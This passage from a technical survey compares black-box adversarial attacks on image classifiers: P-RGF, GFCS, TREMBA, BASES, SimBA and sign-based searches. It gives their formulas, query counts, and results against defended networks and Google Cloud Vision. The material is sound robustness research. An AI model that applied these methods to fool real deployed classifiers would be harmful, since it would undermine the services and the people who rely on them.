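Suppose the random slopes on Inception-v3 have a root mean square of 0.001. The gradient's length is then about 0.001 × √268,203 = 0.518. If the slope along $v$ is 0.052, the similarity is about 0.1.

Estimating a length takes far fewer queries than estimating a direction, because a length is a single number. Cheng and colleagues use ten random directions, which gives a typical error of about 22%, and repeat the measurement only every ten steps because the length changes slowly. If $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker reverses $v$, so a surrogate that reliably points the wrong way is just as useful as one that points the right way.

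### The optimal weight

The best $\lambda$ minimizes the expected squared error of the estimate after the best possible rescaling. The rescaling makes sense because the attack uses only the estimate's direction. The solution is

$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2k-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2k-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 dk - \alpha^4 d(d+2k-2) - 1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2k-1}{d+2k-2} \end{cases}$$

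If the surrogate is useless, $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda^* = 0$, so the attack doesn't use $v$ and measures random directions as usual. The only loss is the few queries used to check the surrogate. With a perfect surrogate, $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda^* = 1$, and the attack follows $v$ exactly, like a white-box attack, without measuring any random directions.

$\lambda^*$ switches to 1 very early. The table shows the formula's results for Inception-v3 with 50 directions. The second column gives the number of random directions needed to match the surrogate's accuracy.

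| Surrogate's similarity $\alpha$ | Equivalent random directions | Optimal weight $\lambda^*$ | Similarity of the P-RGF estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0137 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 0.013 | 0.0146 |
| 0.015 | 60 | 0.025 | 0.0163 |
| 0.02 | 107 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | about 2,700 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |

The entry for a similarity of 0.1 follows from the square-root formula for NES. Setting $\sqrt{k/d} = 0.1$ with $d$ = 268,203 gives $k$ = 2,682, and the slightly more exact $\sqrt{k/(d+k-1)}$ gives 2,709. At this similarity, one backward pass through the surrogate replaces about 2,700 queries. Measuring 50 random directions too would raise the similarity only to about 0.101, so P-RGF loses little by skipping them. A step without them takes about three queries instead of more than 50.

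This exchange rate holds for a single step. The attack draws new random directions at every step, so their errors tend to cancel over time, whereas the surrogate's gradient can be wrong in the same way each time. Cheng and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient was closest to the target's at the start of an attack and became less useful later, so its optimal weight fell.

They also tried a simpler combination, which averages an ordinary random-direction estimate with $v$, weighting each roughly in proportion to its similarity to the true gradient. On Inception-v3, this version drops the random directions once $v$'s similarity to the true gradient reaches about 0.0097, compared with 0.019 for P-RGF.

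### Results with and without the surrogate

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, untargeted attacks, a budget of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The L2 bound was $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, or 16.4 for Inception-v3, more than three times the bound of 5 in the bandit attack's tests. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks. The last two columns show results with tiling added, which is the bandit attack's prior about neighbouring pixels.

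| Target | No surrogate | P-RGF | Tiling, no surrogate | Tiling, P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.1%, 910 | 99.1%, 649 |
| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 331 | 100%, 372 | 99.8%, 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.6%, 265 | 99.7%, 429 | 99.6%, 232 |
| JPEG compression | 41.5%, 3,126 | 61.4%, 2,419 | 70.4%, 2,828 | 81.1%, 2,120 |
| Random changes to the input | 19.5%, 3,259 | 60.4%, 2,153 | 54.9%, 2,819 | 82.3%, 1,816 |
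| Denoising network | 50.3%, 3,569 | 51.4%, 2,858 | 83.7%, 2,230 | 89.6%, 1,784 |

On the three undefended networks, the surrogate cut the mean query count by 43% to 61% without tiling and by 29% to 46% with it. The largest saving was on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. Tiling is a strong alternative to a surrogate because it needs no second model. On VGG-16 the full bandit attack averaged 278 queries, fewer than P-RGF without tiling, but it failed on 5.1% of the photographs, compared with 0.4% for P-RGF.

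Choosing the weight well mattered as much as having a surrogate. P-RGF still needed 1,119 queries on Inception-v3 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, and 1,021 with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.05. Both fixed-weight versions measure all 50 directions at every step, so much of the adaptive version's advantage probably comes from the steps where it measures none.

The last three rows are defences that alter the image before classifying it. Against random changes, the surrogate tripled the success rate. Such changes make measured slopes unreliable but leave the surrogate's gradient untouched, which probably explains the gain. P-RGF hardly raised the success rate against the denoising network without tiling, but the averaging version reached 66.6%, so the surrogate did contain useful information. (For all three defences, the attacker smoothed the surrogate's gradient first.)

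In 2026, Javeri and colleagues still presented surrogate-based and query-based attacks as separate strategies, and designed their defence for query-based attacks. The results against random changes suggest that a defence can look much stronger when nobody tests it against attacks that combine the two.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019), P-RGF with tiling succeeded less often than plain NES on all three MNIST networks tested. Its lowest success rate on them was 39.9%, against 90.3% for NES. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, it reached 22.4% and NES 32.2%. Huang and Zhang argue that a surrogate's gradient is local and sometimes misleading. In theory, P-RGF's optimal weight protects against a bad surrogate, so tiling may be part of the problem, because it discards detail and small images have little to lose.

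### Several surrogates, one gradient at a time

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the bandit attack's running estimate of the gradient but replaces the random vector tested in each round with the gradient of a surrogate picked at random from a small set. The search therefore stays within the span of the surrogates' gradients at the images it visits.

The gradients of a few surrogates span few directions, and the target's gradient may lie mostly outside that span. To get more varied directions, the attack uses dropout, switching off a share of each surrogate's internal units, chosen at random, before computing its gradient. The share starts at 5% and rises to 50%. Each random selection gives a slightly different network and so a different gradient direction.

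On Inception-v3, with three surrogates and an L-infinity bound of 0.05, Subspace Attack failed on 1.1% of the photographs and needed a median of 96 queries. The bandit attack failed on 4.2% and needed a median of 222. Subspace Attack's advantage was smaller for targeted attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the mean only from 5,003 queries to 4,360, though it reduced the median from 1,510 to 690.

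Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, go further and estimate no gradient. Their attack, GFCS, takes a step of fixed length along a surrogate's gradient and keeps it if the target's margin improves. If not, it tries the opposite step, then the next surrogate. It uses a random mixture of the gradients of a surrogate's 1,000 class scores only when every surrogate has failed at the current image. After the first step that helps, it returns to the plain gradients.

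With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate and the same L2 bound as the P-RGF tests, GFCS used a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception-v3. It succeeded on at least 98.6% of the photographs for each network. Without the fallback, success on Inception-v3 dropped to 38.3%. Using four surrogates raised that figure to 80.2% and, with the fallback, cut the median from 18 queries to 9.

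In the same tests, the number of queries P-RGF needed depended heavily on its settings. Its median on Inception-v3 was 282 queries with its own defaults and 90 with the defaults of a later attack.

Lord and colleagues also tested whether a good fixed list of directions could replace the surrogate during the attack. They collected many adversarial directions from a network, extracted their principal components and searched along those. This worked about as well as searching along simple low-frequency wave patterns, and far worse than GFCS. A surrogate does better because it gives a new direction for each image and each step.

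### Starting from an image that fools the surrogate

The attacker can also use the surrogate just once, to build a starting image. In Huang and Zhang's tests, NES needed an average of 651 queries for an untargeted attack on the network VGG-19 at a bound of 0.05, but only 74 when it started from an image that already fooled four surrogates. At the tighter bound of 0.031, the average fell less, from 924 to 441. Targeted examples transfer less well, so targeted attacks at that bound benefited less, with reductions ranging from 44% on VGG-19 to 9% on MobileNetV2.

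Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, start a query attack from images that fool local models, then retrain those models on the labels the target returns. They also attack the most promising images first. With this ordering, a handful of queries per adversarial example can be enough. That figure applies to an attacker who needs only some successes from a large set of images, so it is not comparable with results from tests in which every image must be attacked.

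### Learning which perturbations transfer

TREMBA, Huang and Zhang's attack, trains an encoder and decoder to produce perturbations that fool a classifier, whereas AutoZOOM's autoencoder is trained only to rebuild photographs. The encoder turns a photograph into a short code, and the decoder turns the code into a perturbation within the bound. Training lowers the surrogates' margin on the perturbed photograph. The attacker then runs NES on the code, starting from the encoder's output and using the target's scores.

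The goal of the targeted test was to make four ImageNet networks label photographs as "tench", a freshwater fish, within an L-infinity bound of 0.031. The averages below count the full limit of 50,000 queries wherever an attack fell short of the best attack's success rate.

| Attack on VGG-19 | Success | Adjusted mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 25.8% | 40,195 |
| NES | 94.9% | 12,283 |
| P-RGF with tiling | 96.1% | 6,951 |
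| P-RGF with tiling, from a transferred start | 98.1% | 2,262 |
| TREMBA | 98.5% | 853 |

TREMBA's perturbations contain visible patterns such as fish scales. Huang and Zhang suggest that different networks rely on the same patterns, which would explain why these perturbations transfer better than noise. Against an ImageNet network with adversarial training, TREMBA used a surrogate that was also adversarially trained and succeeded on 49.6% of the photographs, compared with 29.7% for NES.

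Meta Attack, from *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019), learns to predict gradients instead of perturbations. The attacker trains a network on gradients from several surrogates so that it can adapt quickly to a new classifier, then adjusts the network during the attack using a few slopes measured on the target. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), a later method, CG-Attack, uses a surrogate to learn the distribution it draws perturbations from.

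### Searching over surrogate weights

BASES has the smallest search space of these attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES; Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives each of 20 surrogates a weight and runs PGD on the weighted sum of their losses. Each choice of weights produces one adversarial image, so the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of 268,203 pixel values.

The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, the attack picks one surrogate, makes one image with that surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, queries both, and keeps the weights that give the lower loss on the target. It then moves on to the next surrogate.

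Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks with an L-infinity bound of 0.063. BASES could make up to 50 queries per image, and the other attacks up to 500. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

| Attack | Numbers to search | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2%, 92 | 90.5%, 70 | 85.1%, 100 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1%, 101 | 95.2%, 76 | 92.9%, 86 |
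| BASES | 20 | 95.9%, 3.0 | 99.4%, 1.8 | 99.7%, 1.8 |

Much of this success is plain transfer from a large ensemble. In a smaller test on VGG-19, the first query, before any feedback, succeeded on 54% of the images. Searching over the weights raised that to 96%.

The surrogates also included models closely related to each target: VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16 for VGG-19, two other DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and a larger ResNeXt for ResNeXt-50. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may have no such models available.

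### Costs outside the query count

Query counts exclude the attacker's own computation. BASES needs about 18 seconds on one graphics card to prepare each query with 20 surrogates, so 50 queries take 15 minutes. TREMBA needs a separate generator for each target class, and Huang and Zhang trained theirs on 49,000 photographs. P-RGF and GFCS need much less computation because they compute plain gradients on networks that anyone can download.

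For ImageNet, other people have already trained the surrogates. An attacker whose target does an unusual task may have to train one, and may need to query the target to label the training images, which adds to the attack's query count. Yan and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 give a rough estimate of when the surrogate would save more queries than the labelling used. The bandit attack averaged 713 queries per image, and Subspace Attack averaged 392 with surrogates trained on 2,000 images. If labels from the target worked as well as the true labels used in that test, the savings would exceed the 2,000 labelling queries by the seventh attacked image. With 10,000 training images, Subspace Attack's average falls to 212, and the savings would exceed the labelling queries by the twentieth.

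The objection about the effort of training a surrogate is therefore strong for an attack on one or a few images but weak for a large batch. Its strength also depends on how many queries an attack without a surrogate needs. In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues report that Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeds in a few dozen. A surrogate that saves a few dozen queries per image must be used on many more images to justify its training than one that saves hundreds.

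### Does the surrogate need the target's training data?

*Back in Black* (2021) points out that P-RGF's surrogate was trained on the same data as its target. The ImageNet surrogates in the tests of GFCS and BASES were also trained on their targets' data. Yan and colleagues measured how much sharing training data helps by training the same five surrogate designs on three sets of images. The target was always a CIFAR-10 network.

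| Surrogates' training images | Mean queries, no dropout | Failures, no dropout | Mean queries, dropout to 50% | Failures, dropout to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own 50,000 | 59 | 1.4% | 111 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 others | 239 | 3.2% | 212 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 others | 519 | 9.6% | 392 | 0.3% |

Without dropout, surrogates trained on the target's own training images needed about a ninth as many queries as those trained on the smallest set. Some of that gap comes from the amount of data, since 50,000 images produce a better classifier than 2,000 whether or not the target was trained on them. Even the weakest surrogates needed fewer queries than the bandit attack's 713, and with dropout their failure rate fell below the bandit attack's 1.2%. Published query counts from surrogates that share the target's training data are thus probably too low for a real attack, but the method doesn't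 depend on sharing. All three sets contained labelled pictures of the target's ten classes, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for an attacker without such pictures.

Google Cloud Vision is a harder test because its training data and full list of labels are unknown. With a limit of 500 queries, TREMBA changed the top label of nine out of ten photographs, using an average of 8 queries. NES changed seven and P-RGF five, but ten photographs are too few to rank the three methods. BASES later changed the top label of 91 out of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries. Any change of the top label counted as a success, even to a near-synonym, which is much easier than forcing a chosen label, such as "dog" for a photograph of skiers.

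Differences in architecture can matter too. Cai and colleagues saved the images that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19 and tried them in order on six other networks, using only the predicted labels. The images fooled five of the networks almost every time. They fooled the sixth, a large vision transformer with an architecture quite different from most of the surrogates, in 18% of cases at the first try and 63% by the end.

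## SimBA and one-direction-at-a-time search

SimBA is a random-search attack that needs no surrogate. Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced it in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and implemented it in under 20 lines of code. Lord and colleagues reused its loop of trying a step and then its opposite in GFCS, a more complex attack.

### One direction, at most two queries

The attacker needs a step length $s$ and an orthonormal basis, which is a set of directions that each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. In an untargeted attack, SimBA lowers the probability of the true class. With $\delta$ for the perturbation so far, each round goes as follows:

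1. Pick a direction $q$ at random from those not yet used.
2. Query $x + \delta + s q$. If the true class's probability has fallen, keep the step.
3. If not, query $x + \delta - s q$ and keep that step if the probability has fallen.
4. If neither step helps, discard the direction.

The attack ends when another class has the highest score. A targeted attack keeps the steps that raise the target's probability instead.

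Guo and colleagues needed 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction on average. If exactly one of the two steps always lowered the true class's probability, the average would be 1.5, so both steps must lower it along some directions. This is plausible early in an attack, when that probability is often near its maximum.

### The length of the perturbation

After $T$ accepted steps, the perturbation is a sum of $T$ directions, each multiplied by $s$ or $-s$. Its squared length contains the squared length of every step, plus a product for every pair of steps. The products are all zero because the directions are perpendicular, which leaves

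$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s^2 = T s^2 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = s\sqrt{T}$$

Clipping the image to valid values can only shorten the perturbation, so $s\sqrt{T}$ is an upper bound. With steps of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a length of 5 after $(5/0.2)^2 = 625$ accepted steps. If all 625 steps pointed the same way, its length would be 125.

As long as the probability falls in proportion to the step length, doubling $s$ halves the number of steps $T$. This multiplies the final length $s\sqrt{T}$ by $\sqrt{2}$, an increase of about 41%.

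### Single pixels and broad waves

Guo and colleagues tested two bases. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour value of one pixel, so a step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The other version, SimBA-DCT, uses the patterns of the discrete cosine transform. In one colour channel of an $n \times n$ image, each pattern has the form

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi a (i + \tfrac12)}{n}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi b (j + \tfrac12)}{n}\Big)$$

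at row $i$ and column $j$, scaled to length 1. The whole numbers $a$ and $b$ set how many half-waves fit down and across the image. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out.

On ResNet-50, at least one of the two steps lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency cosine directions but only 73% of the pixel directions. The average fall was also larger for the cosine directions.

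The slope along a direction is the sum of the gradient's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. For a direction that changes a single pixel value, the slope is one entry of the gradient. A broad wave on a 224 × 224 image combines 50,176 entries, with weights of around 1/224. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, which the bandit attack exploits with its tiles, so the entries under each crest of the wave add up. If the entries were unrelated, they would mostly cancel, and the total would be about as large as one typical entry.

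A steeper slope also makes it less likely that both steps fail. If $m$ is the slope of the probability along $q$ and $c$ is its curvature, a step changes the probability by about $\pm s m + s^2 c / 2$. Both steps raise the probability only when $sc/2$ is greater than $|m|$, which requires the probability to be nearly flat along $q$ and curve upward.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already reported that random perturbations fool classifiers more often when restricted to low frequencies, although too narrow a band lowers the success rate. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) attributes the advantage to removing high frequencies, not just to searching fewer dimensions. The score-based attack *GSBA$^K$* (2025) still uses the cosine basis, drawing its noise from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions out of 150,528. Lord and colleagues found that principal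 components of adversarial directions did no better than the cosine basis, and concluded that a well-tuned cosine basis is probably about as good as a fixed basis can be for SimBA.

A cosine step of 0.2 changes each value in a 224 × 224 image by at most 0.0018, which is less than half an intensity level. Rounding to 8-bit values would erase the first step, as it would ZOO's tiny steps, so an attacker who has to upload ordinary image files needs a larger step.

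### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They used steps of 0.2 and tried up to 10,000 directions per photograph in untargeted attacks and 30,000 in targeted ones.

| Goal | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |
| Untargeted | Bandit attack | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
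| Untargeted | SimBA, pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| Untargeted | SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| Targeted | NES | 98.7% | 20,614 | 11.39 |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM (on Inception-v3) | 100% | 13,525 | 26.74 |
| Targeted | SimBA, pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| Targeted | SimBA-DCT | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |

The table probably exaggerates SimBA's advantage. Guo and colleagues ran NES and the bandit attack with default settings, and NES needed more queries for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones, which suggests that the defaults suited it badly. The bandit attack's creators had reported a mean of 1,858 queries on Inception-v3 with an L2 bound of 5. SimBA had no such bound, and its targeted perturbations were longer than 5 on average. When Andriushchenko and colleagues imposed that bound on untargeted attacks against ResNet-50, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the photographs. Lord and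 colleagues object to tests that let SimBA run without a bound and then count perturbations that exceed it as failures, and would instead project the image back inside the bound after each step.

The cosine version was faster than the pixel version on a typical photograph but less reliable. Its median was 582 queries for untargeted attacks and 4,854 for targeted attacks, compared with 944 and 7,038 for the pixel version. But its mean for targeted attacks was higher, because a minority of photographs took very many queries. It failed on a few even after 60,000 queries, perhaps because no low-frequency perturbation it could reach would produce the target class.

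The number of queries needed also depended on the network. On DenseNet-121, almost every untargeted attack succeeded within 6,000 queries using pixels and 4,000 using cosines, while some photographs took more than 10,000 queries on Inception-v3. The cosine basis didn't help on CIFAR-10's small images. Targeted attacks there always succeeded, taking a mean of 322 queries with pixels and 353 with cosines.

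### Fifty pictures on Google Cloud Vision

In their attack on Google Cloud Vision, Ilyas and colleagues showed one photograph per goal. Guo and colleagues ran SimBA against the same service on 50 random images, which gives a rough success rate. They aimed to remove the service's top three labels for each image and used the highest score among those three as the loss.

SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per image at the time. A label-only attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries, but it received less information from each query.

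In Guo and colleagues' example, the attack changed the service's top label for a picture of camera equipment from "camera accessory" to "weapon". But the service had already labeled the original picture "gun" with a score of 61%, so the attack only had to strengthen an existing mistake.

### Small steps that stay in place

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out two reasons why SimBA can waste queries: its steps are small, and it cannot undo a bad one.

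An L2 bound of 5 limits the squared length of the perturbation to 25. Each accepted step of 0.2 uses 0.04 of this, however little it lowers the probability, so the bound allows 625 accepted steps. For a linear loss whose gradient entries are normally distributed, the slope along a pixel direction has an average size of about $0.8\,\|g\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. After $T$ accepted steps, the cosine similarity between the perturbation and the best direction is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{T/d}$, which is only 0.05 for 625 steps on ResNet-50.

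SimBA's steps are permanent because it uses each direction once and all the others are perpendicular to it. Darkening a pixel may lower the true class's probability early in an attack, but after 300 further changes to the image, the same darkening may raise it. No later step can restore the pixel. Square Attack, another random search, can overwrite its earlier changes.

Noise makes this worse, since a misleading score can cause SimBA to permanently accept a step that hurts the attack. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) added random noise to every image sent to ResNet-50, and SimBA's failure rate rose from 28% to 61%.

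### Better directions and larger steps

Several variants replace the fixed basis with directions from surrogate models. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) introduced SimBA-ODS, which uses random mixtures of class-score gradients. GFCS later adopted these directions as its fallback. With four surrogates and 300 photographs, SimBA-ODS averaged 242 queries on ResNet-50 in untargeted attacks, compared with 909 for SimBA-DCT, and 3,503 in targeted attacks, compared with 7,114.

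The new directions are not perpendicular, so a later step can partly reverse an earlier one. The perturbation's length is also no longer bounded by $s\sqrt{T}$ and could grow to $sT$ in the worst case. In practice, the perturbations were about half as long as SimBA-DCT's because the attack needed fewer steps.

Tashiro and colleagues kept the step length at 0.2. Lord and colleagues raised it to 2, with an L2 bound of 16.4 and one surrogate. The median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 275 to 36, and the success rate rose from 95.1% to 98.5%. Projecting the image back inside the bound shrinks the earlier steps, which leaves room for new ones. The pixel version could not use steps this long, because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

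*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimBA+, which still searches over pixels. It picks a pixel value with a probability proportional to the size of the surrogate's gradient there, and spreads the change over neighbouring pixels. On Inception-v3, this lowered the mean number of queries from 875 to 725. SimBA++ alternates this search with a transfer attack built on the surrogate, which lowered the mean to 296. The transfer attack alone succeeded on only 49% of the photographs, but it gave the search a good starting point and helped it when it got stuck. Retraining the surrogate on the target's scores during the attack reduced the mean to 244.

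Other variants need no surrogate. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) replaces SimBA's single pass with a weighted random walk over low-frequency dimensions. According to *Back in Black*, the walk records the changes in each dimension and uses them to set the probabilities for the next change. *DP-TRAE* (2025), a method for protecting private images from automatic recognition, changes blocks of neighbouring pixels together to save queries.

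### Drifting between wrong classes

SimBA's original loss can also waste queries. Lowering the true class's probability favours no particular wrong class, so the freed probability may spread over many of them without any taking the lead. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They propose running SimBA as usual for a few rounds, then picking the leading wrong class and raising its probability for the rest of the attack.

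They tested this with cosine directions, an L-infinity bound of 0.031 and 100 photographs. SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70% on ResNet-50 and from 46% to 52% on a vision transformer, but by only 1 to 5 percentage points on three other networks. On ResNet-50, fixing on a random wrong class reduced the success rate to 14%. The remedy made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks. For most photographs, the attack on these two networks either succeeded within 100 rounds or never did, which left few cases where a better loss could help.

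The margin loss avoids drift more simply because it always uses the highest-scoring other class. Tariolle and Yger found that their remedy added nothing to Square Attack with this loss, but they did not report the same comparison for SimBA. Tashiro et al. and Yang et al. had already run SimBA with the margin loss in 2020, so an attacker who sees all the scores may not need the remedy.

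## Parsimonious and SignHunter, which search over signs

SimBA starts from the original image and changes it in small steps. Parsimonious and SignHunter, two attacks from 2019, change nearly every value in the image by the full amount an L-infinity bound allows, starting with the first query. They search only for the sign of each change, which determines whether the value goes up or down.

### Why the search can stay at the corners

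The perturbations within an L-infinity bound $\epsilon$ form a box, and its corners are the perturbations in which every entry is either $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. If the loss is linear with slopes $g_1, \dots, g_d$, then

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i$$

Each term contains a single entry of $\delta$, so the attacker can minimize the terms separately. A term with a positive slope is lowest at $\delta_i = -\epsilon$, and a term with a negative slope is lowest at $\delta_i = \epsilon$. The best perturbation is therefore a corner, and it lowers the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, takes this step once, using the exact gradient. Moon, An and Song introduced the Parsimonious attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. They note that PGD solves the same linear problem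 repeatedly, with an updated gradient each time.

In a network, the slopes change with the image, so the loss can fall and then rise again as a value moves towards its limit. The lowest loss may therefore lie inside the box. The best sign for one value can also depend on the signs of the others, so the attacker can no longer choose each sign separately.

Moon, An and Song ran PGD to convergence against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that most entries of the perturbation ended at $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. They report similar results on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the best perturbation is at a corner of the box, because PGD takes fixed-size steps and so pushes any entry whose gradient keeps the same sign to the limit. But an attacker needs only a point that the classifier gets wrong, not the best one, and the success rates of the two attacks show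 that there is usually such a point among the corners.

Andriushchenko and colleagues note an exception for very dark and very bright values. A value of 0.02 cannot fall by 0.05, so it stops at zero.

For Inception-v3, there are $2^{268{,}203}$ corners, a number with more than 80,000 digits. Both attacks make the search manageable by giving whole blocks of values the same sign.

### Parsimonious: adding and removing blocks

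Let $S$ be the set of blocks that the attacker raises by $\epsilon$. The attacker lowers all the other blocks by $\epsilon$, so choosing $S$ determines the whole image. Let $F(S)$ be the classifier's training loss on that image, which the attack tries to raise. The gain from adding a block $e$ is

$$\Delta(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S)$$

On ImageNet, the attack divides a 256 × 256 perturbation into blocks 32 pixels wide, separately for each colour channel, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks. It stretches the perturbation to 299 × 299 before adding it to the photograph. $S$ starts empty, so the first image is the original with every value lowered. The search then goes as follows:

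1. Measure the gain from adding each block on its own, and rank the blocks by gain.
2. Measure the top block again, because earlier additions may have changed its gain. If its new gain is positive and still higher than the next block's recorded gain, add the block. If another block now ranks higher, put it back in the ranking with its new gain. Stop when the top block's new gain is the highest but not positive.
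3. Remove blocks from $S$ in the same way, as long as removing them raises the loss.
4. Split each block into four smaller blocks that keep its sign, and repeat on the finer grid.

The attack works through 64 blocks at a time, so it can start improving the image before it has measured all 192. It stops as soon as the classifier misclassifies the image.

Step 2 saves most of the queries because it usually measures only a few blocks near the top of the ranking, whereas a plain greedy search would measure every remaining block again before each addition. This is safe if gains can only shrink as $S$ grows, because an old measurement is then an upper limit on the current gain. If gains can grow, the attack may miss a block that has become valuable.

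### What submodularity would guarantee

A set function is submodular if adding an element to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. For every $A \subseteq B$ and every $e$ outside $B$,

$$\Delta(e \mid A) \geq \Delta(e \mid B)$$

Adding and removing blocks until no single change raises the loss produces a set $S$. If $F$ were submodular and never negative, either $S$ or its complement, which reverses all the signs, would be guaranteed to reach at least a third of the highest loss at any corner.

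$F$ is not submodular, and Moon, An and Song give a counterexample with two pixels. Both pixels start at 0, $\epsilon$ is 1, and the training loss is $\log(1 + e^{x_1 + x_2})$, as for a simple linear classifier. The loss is 0.13 with both pixels lowered, 0.69 with one raised and the other lowered, and 2.13 with both raised. Raising the second pixel therefore increases the loss by 0.57 if the first is lowered and by 1.43 if the first is raised.

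In this example, the second gain is larger only because the training loss is curved. The pixels themselves don't interact, and the log margin that ZOO uses would fall by exactly 2 each time. In a deep network, the pixels can also interact.

The authors prove a weaker guarantee for functions that are close to submodular. If $C$ is the best set, then either $S$ or its complement has a loss of at least

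$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(F(C) + \xi\lambda\big)$$

provided the expression in brackets isn't negative. Here $\lambda$ is zero for a submodular function and otherwise negative. It measures how far the joint gain from adding two blocks can exceed the sum of their separate gains, in the worst case. The factor $\xi$ is a count of pairs of blocks. If $S$ and $C$ each contain half of the 192 blocks and share 48, $\xi$ is 9,168. A violation of only 0.001 would then subtract about 9 from $F(C)$, which is as much as the whole training loss when the true class has a probability of 0.0001. The guarantee is therefore probably empty for real networks. The practical attack also makes only one pass of additions and removals per grid, so it may stop before reaching the kind of solution the theorem covers.

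The stronger support for the method comes from an experiment on 100 CIFAR-10 images, in which the full search reached a slightly higher loss than white-box PGD, and additions alone reached about the same loss.

### Results for Parsimonious

Moon, An and Song compared their attack with NES and the bandit attack under L-infinity bounds. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

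| Test | Bound | Query budget | NES | Bandit attack | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.05 | 10,000 | 80.3%, 1,660 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 98.5%, 722 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.01 | 10,000 | 48.2%, 3,598 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 81.3%, 2,141 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.7%, 16,284 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.9%, 7,485 |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, untargeted | 0.031 | 20,000 | 29.5%, 2,872 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 48.0%, 1,261 |

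The comparison is fairer than many in this field. In the first test, the bandit attack used the latest settings supplied by its creators, and Moon, An and Song tuned it themselves for the other tests. Their attack has no step size or probe distance to tune, since every change is as large as the bound allows.

In the first test, the median attack took 237 queries. Measuring each of the 192 starting blocks once takes almost that many, so a typical attack ended on the coarsest grid or soon after leaving it. The finer grids matter more when the bound is tight or the attacker needs a particular wrong class.

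### SignHunter: flipping halves, then quarters

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, start from the gradient instead of the box. They look for the sign vector $q$, with every entry 1 or −1, along which the loss falls fastest. The attacker measures the slope along $q$ with a finite difference between $L(x + \epsilon q)$ and $L(x)$. $L(x)$ and $\epsilon$ are the same for every $q$, so the attacker can compare two sign vectors by comparing the losses of their perturbed images. The step is as long as the bound allows, so every queried image could be an adversarial example. NES, in contrast, uses most of its queries on images very close to the current one.

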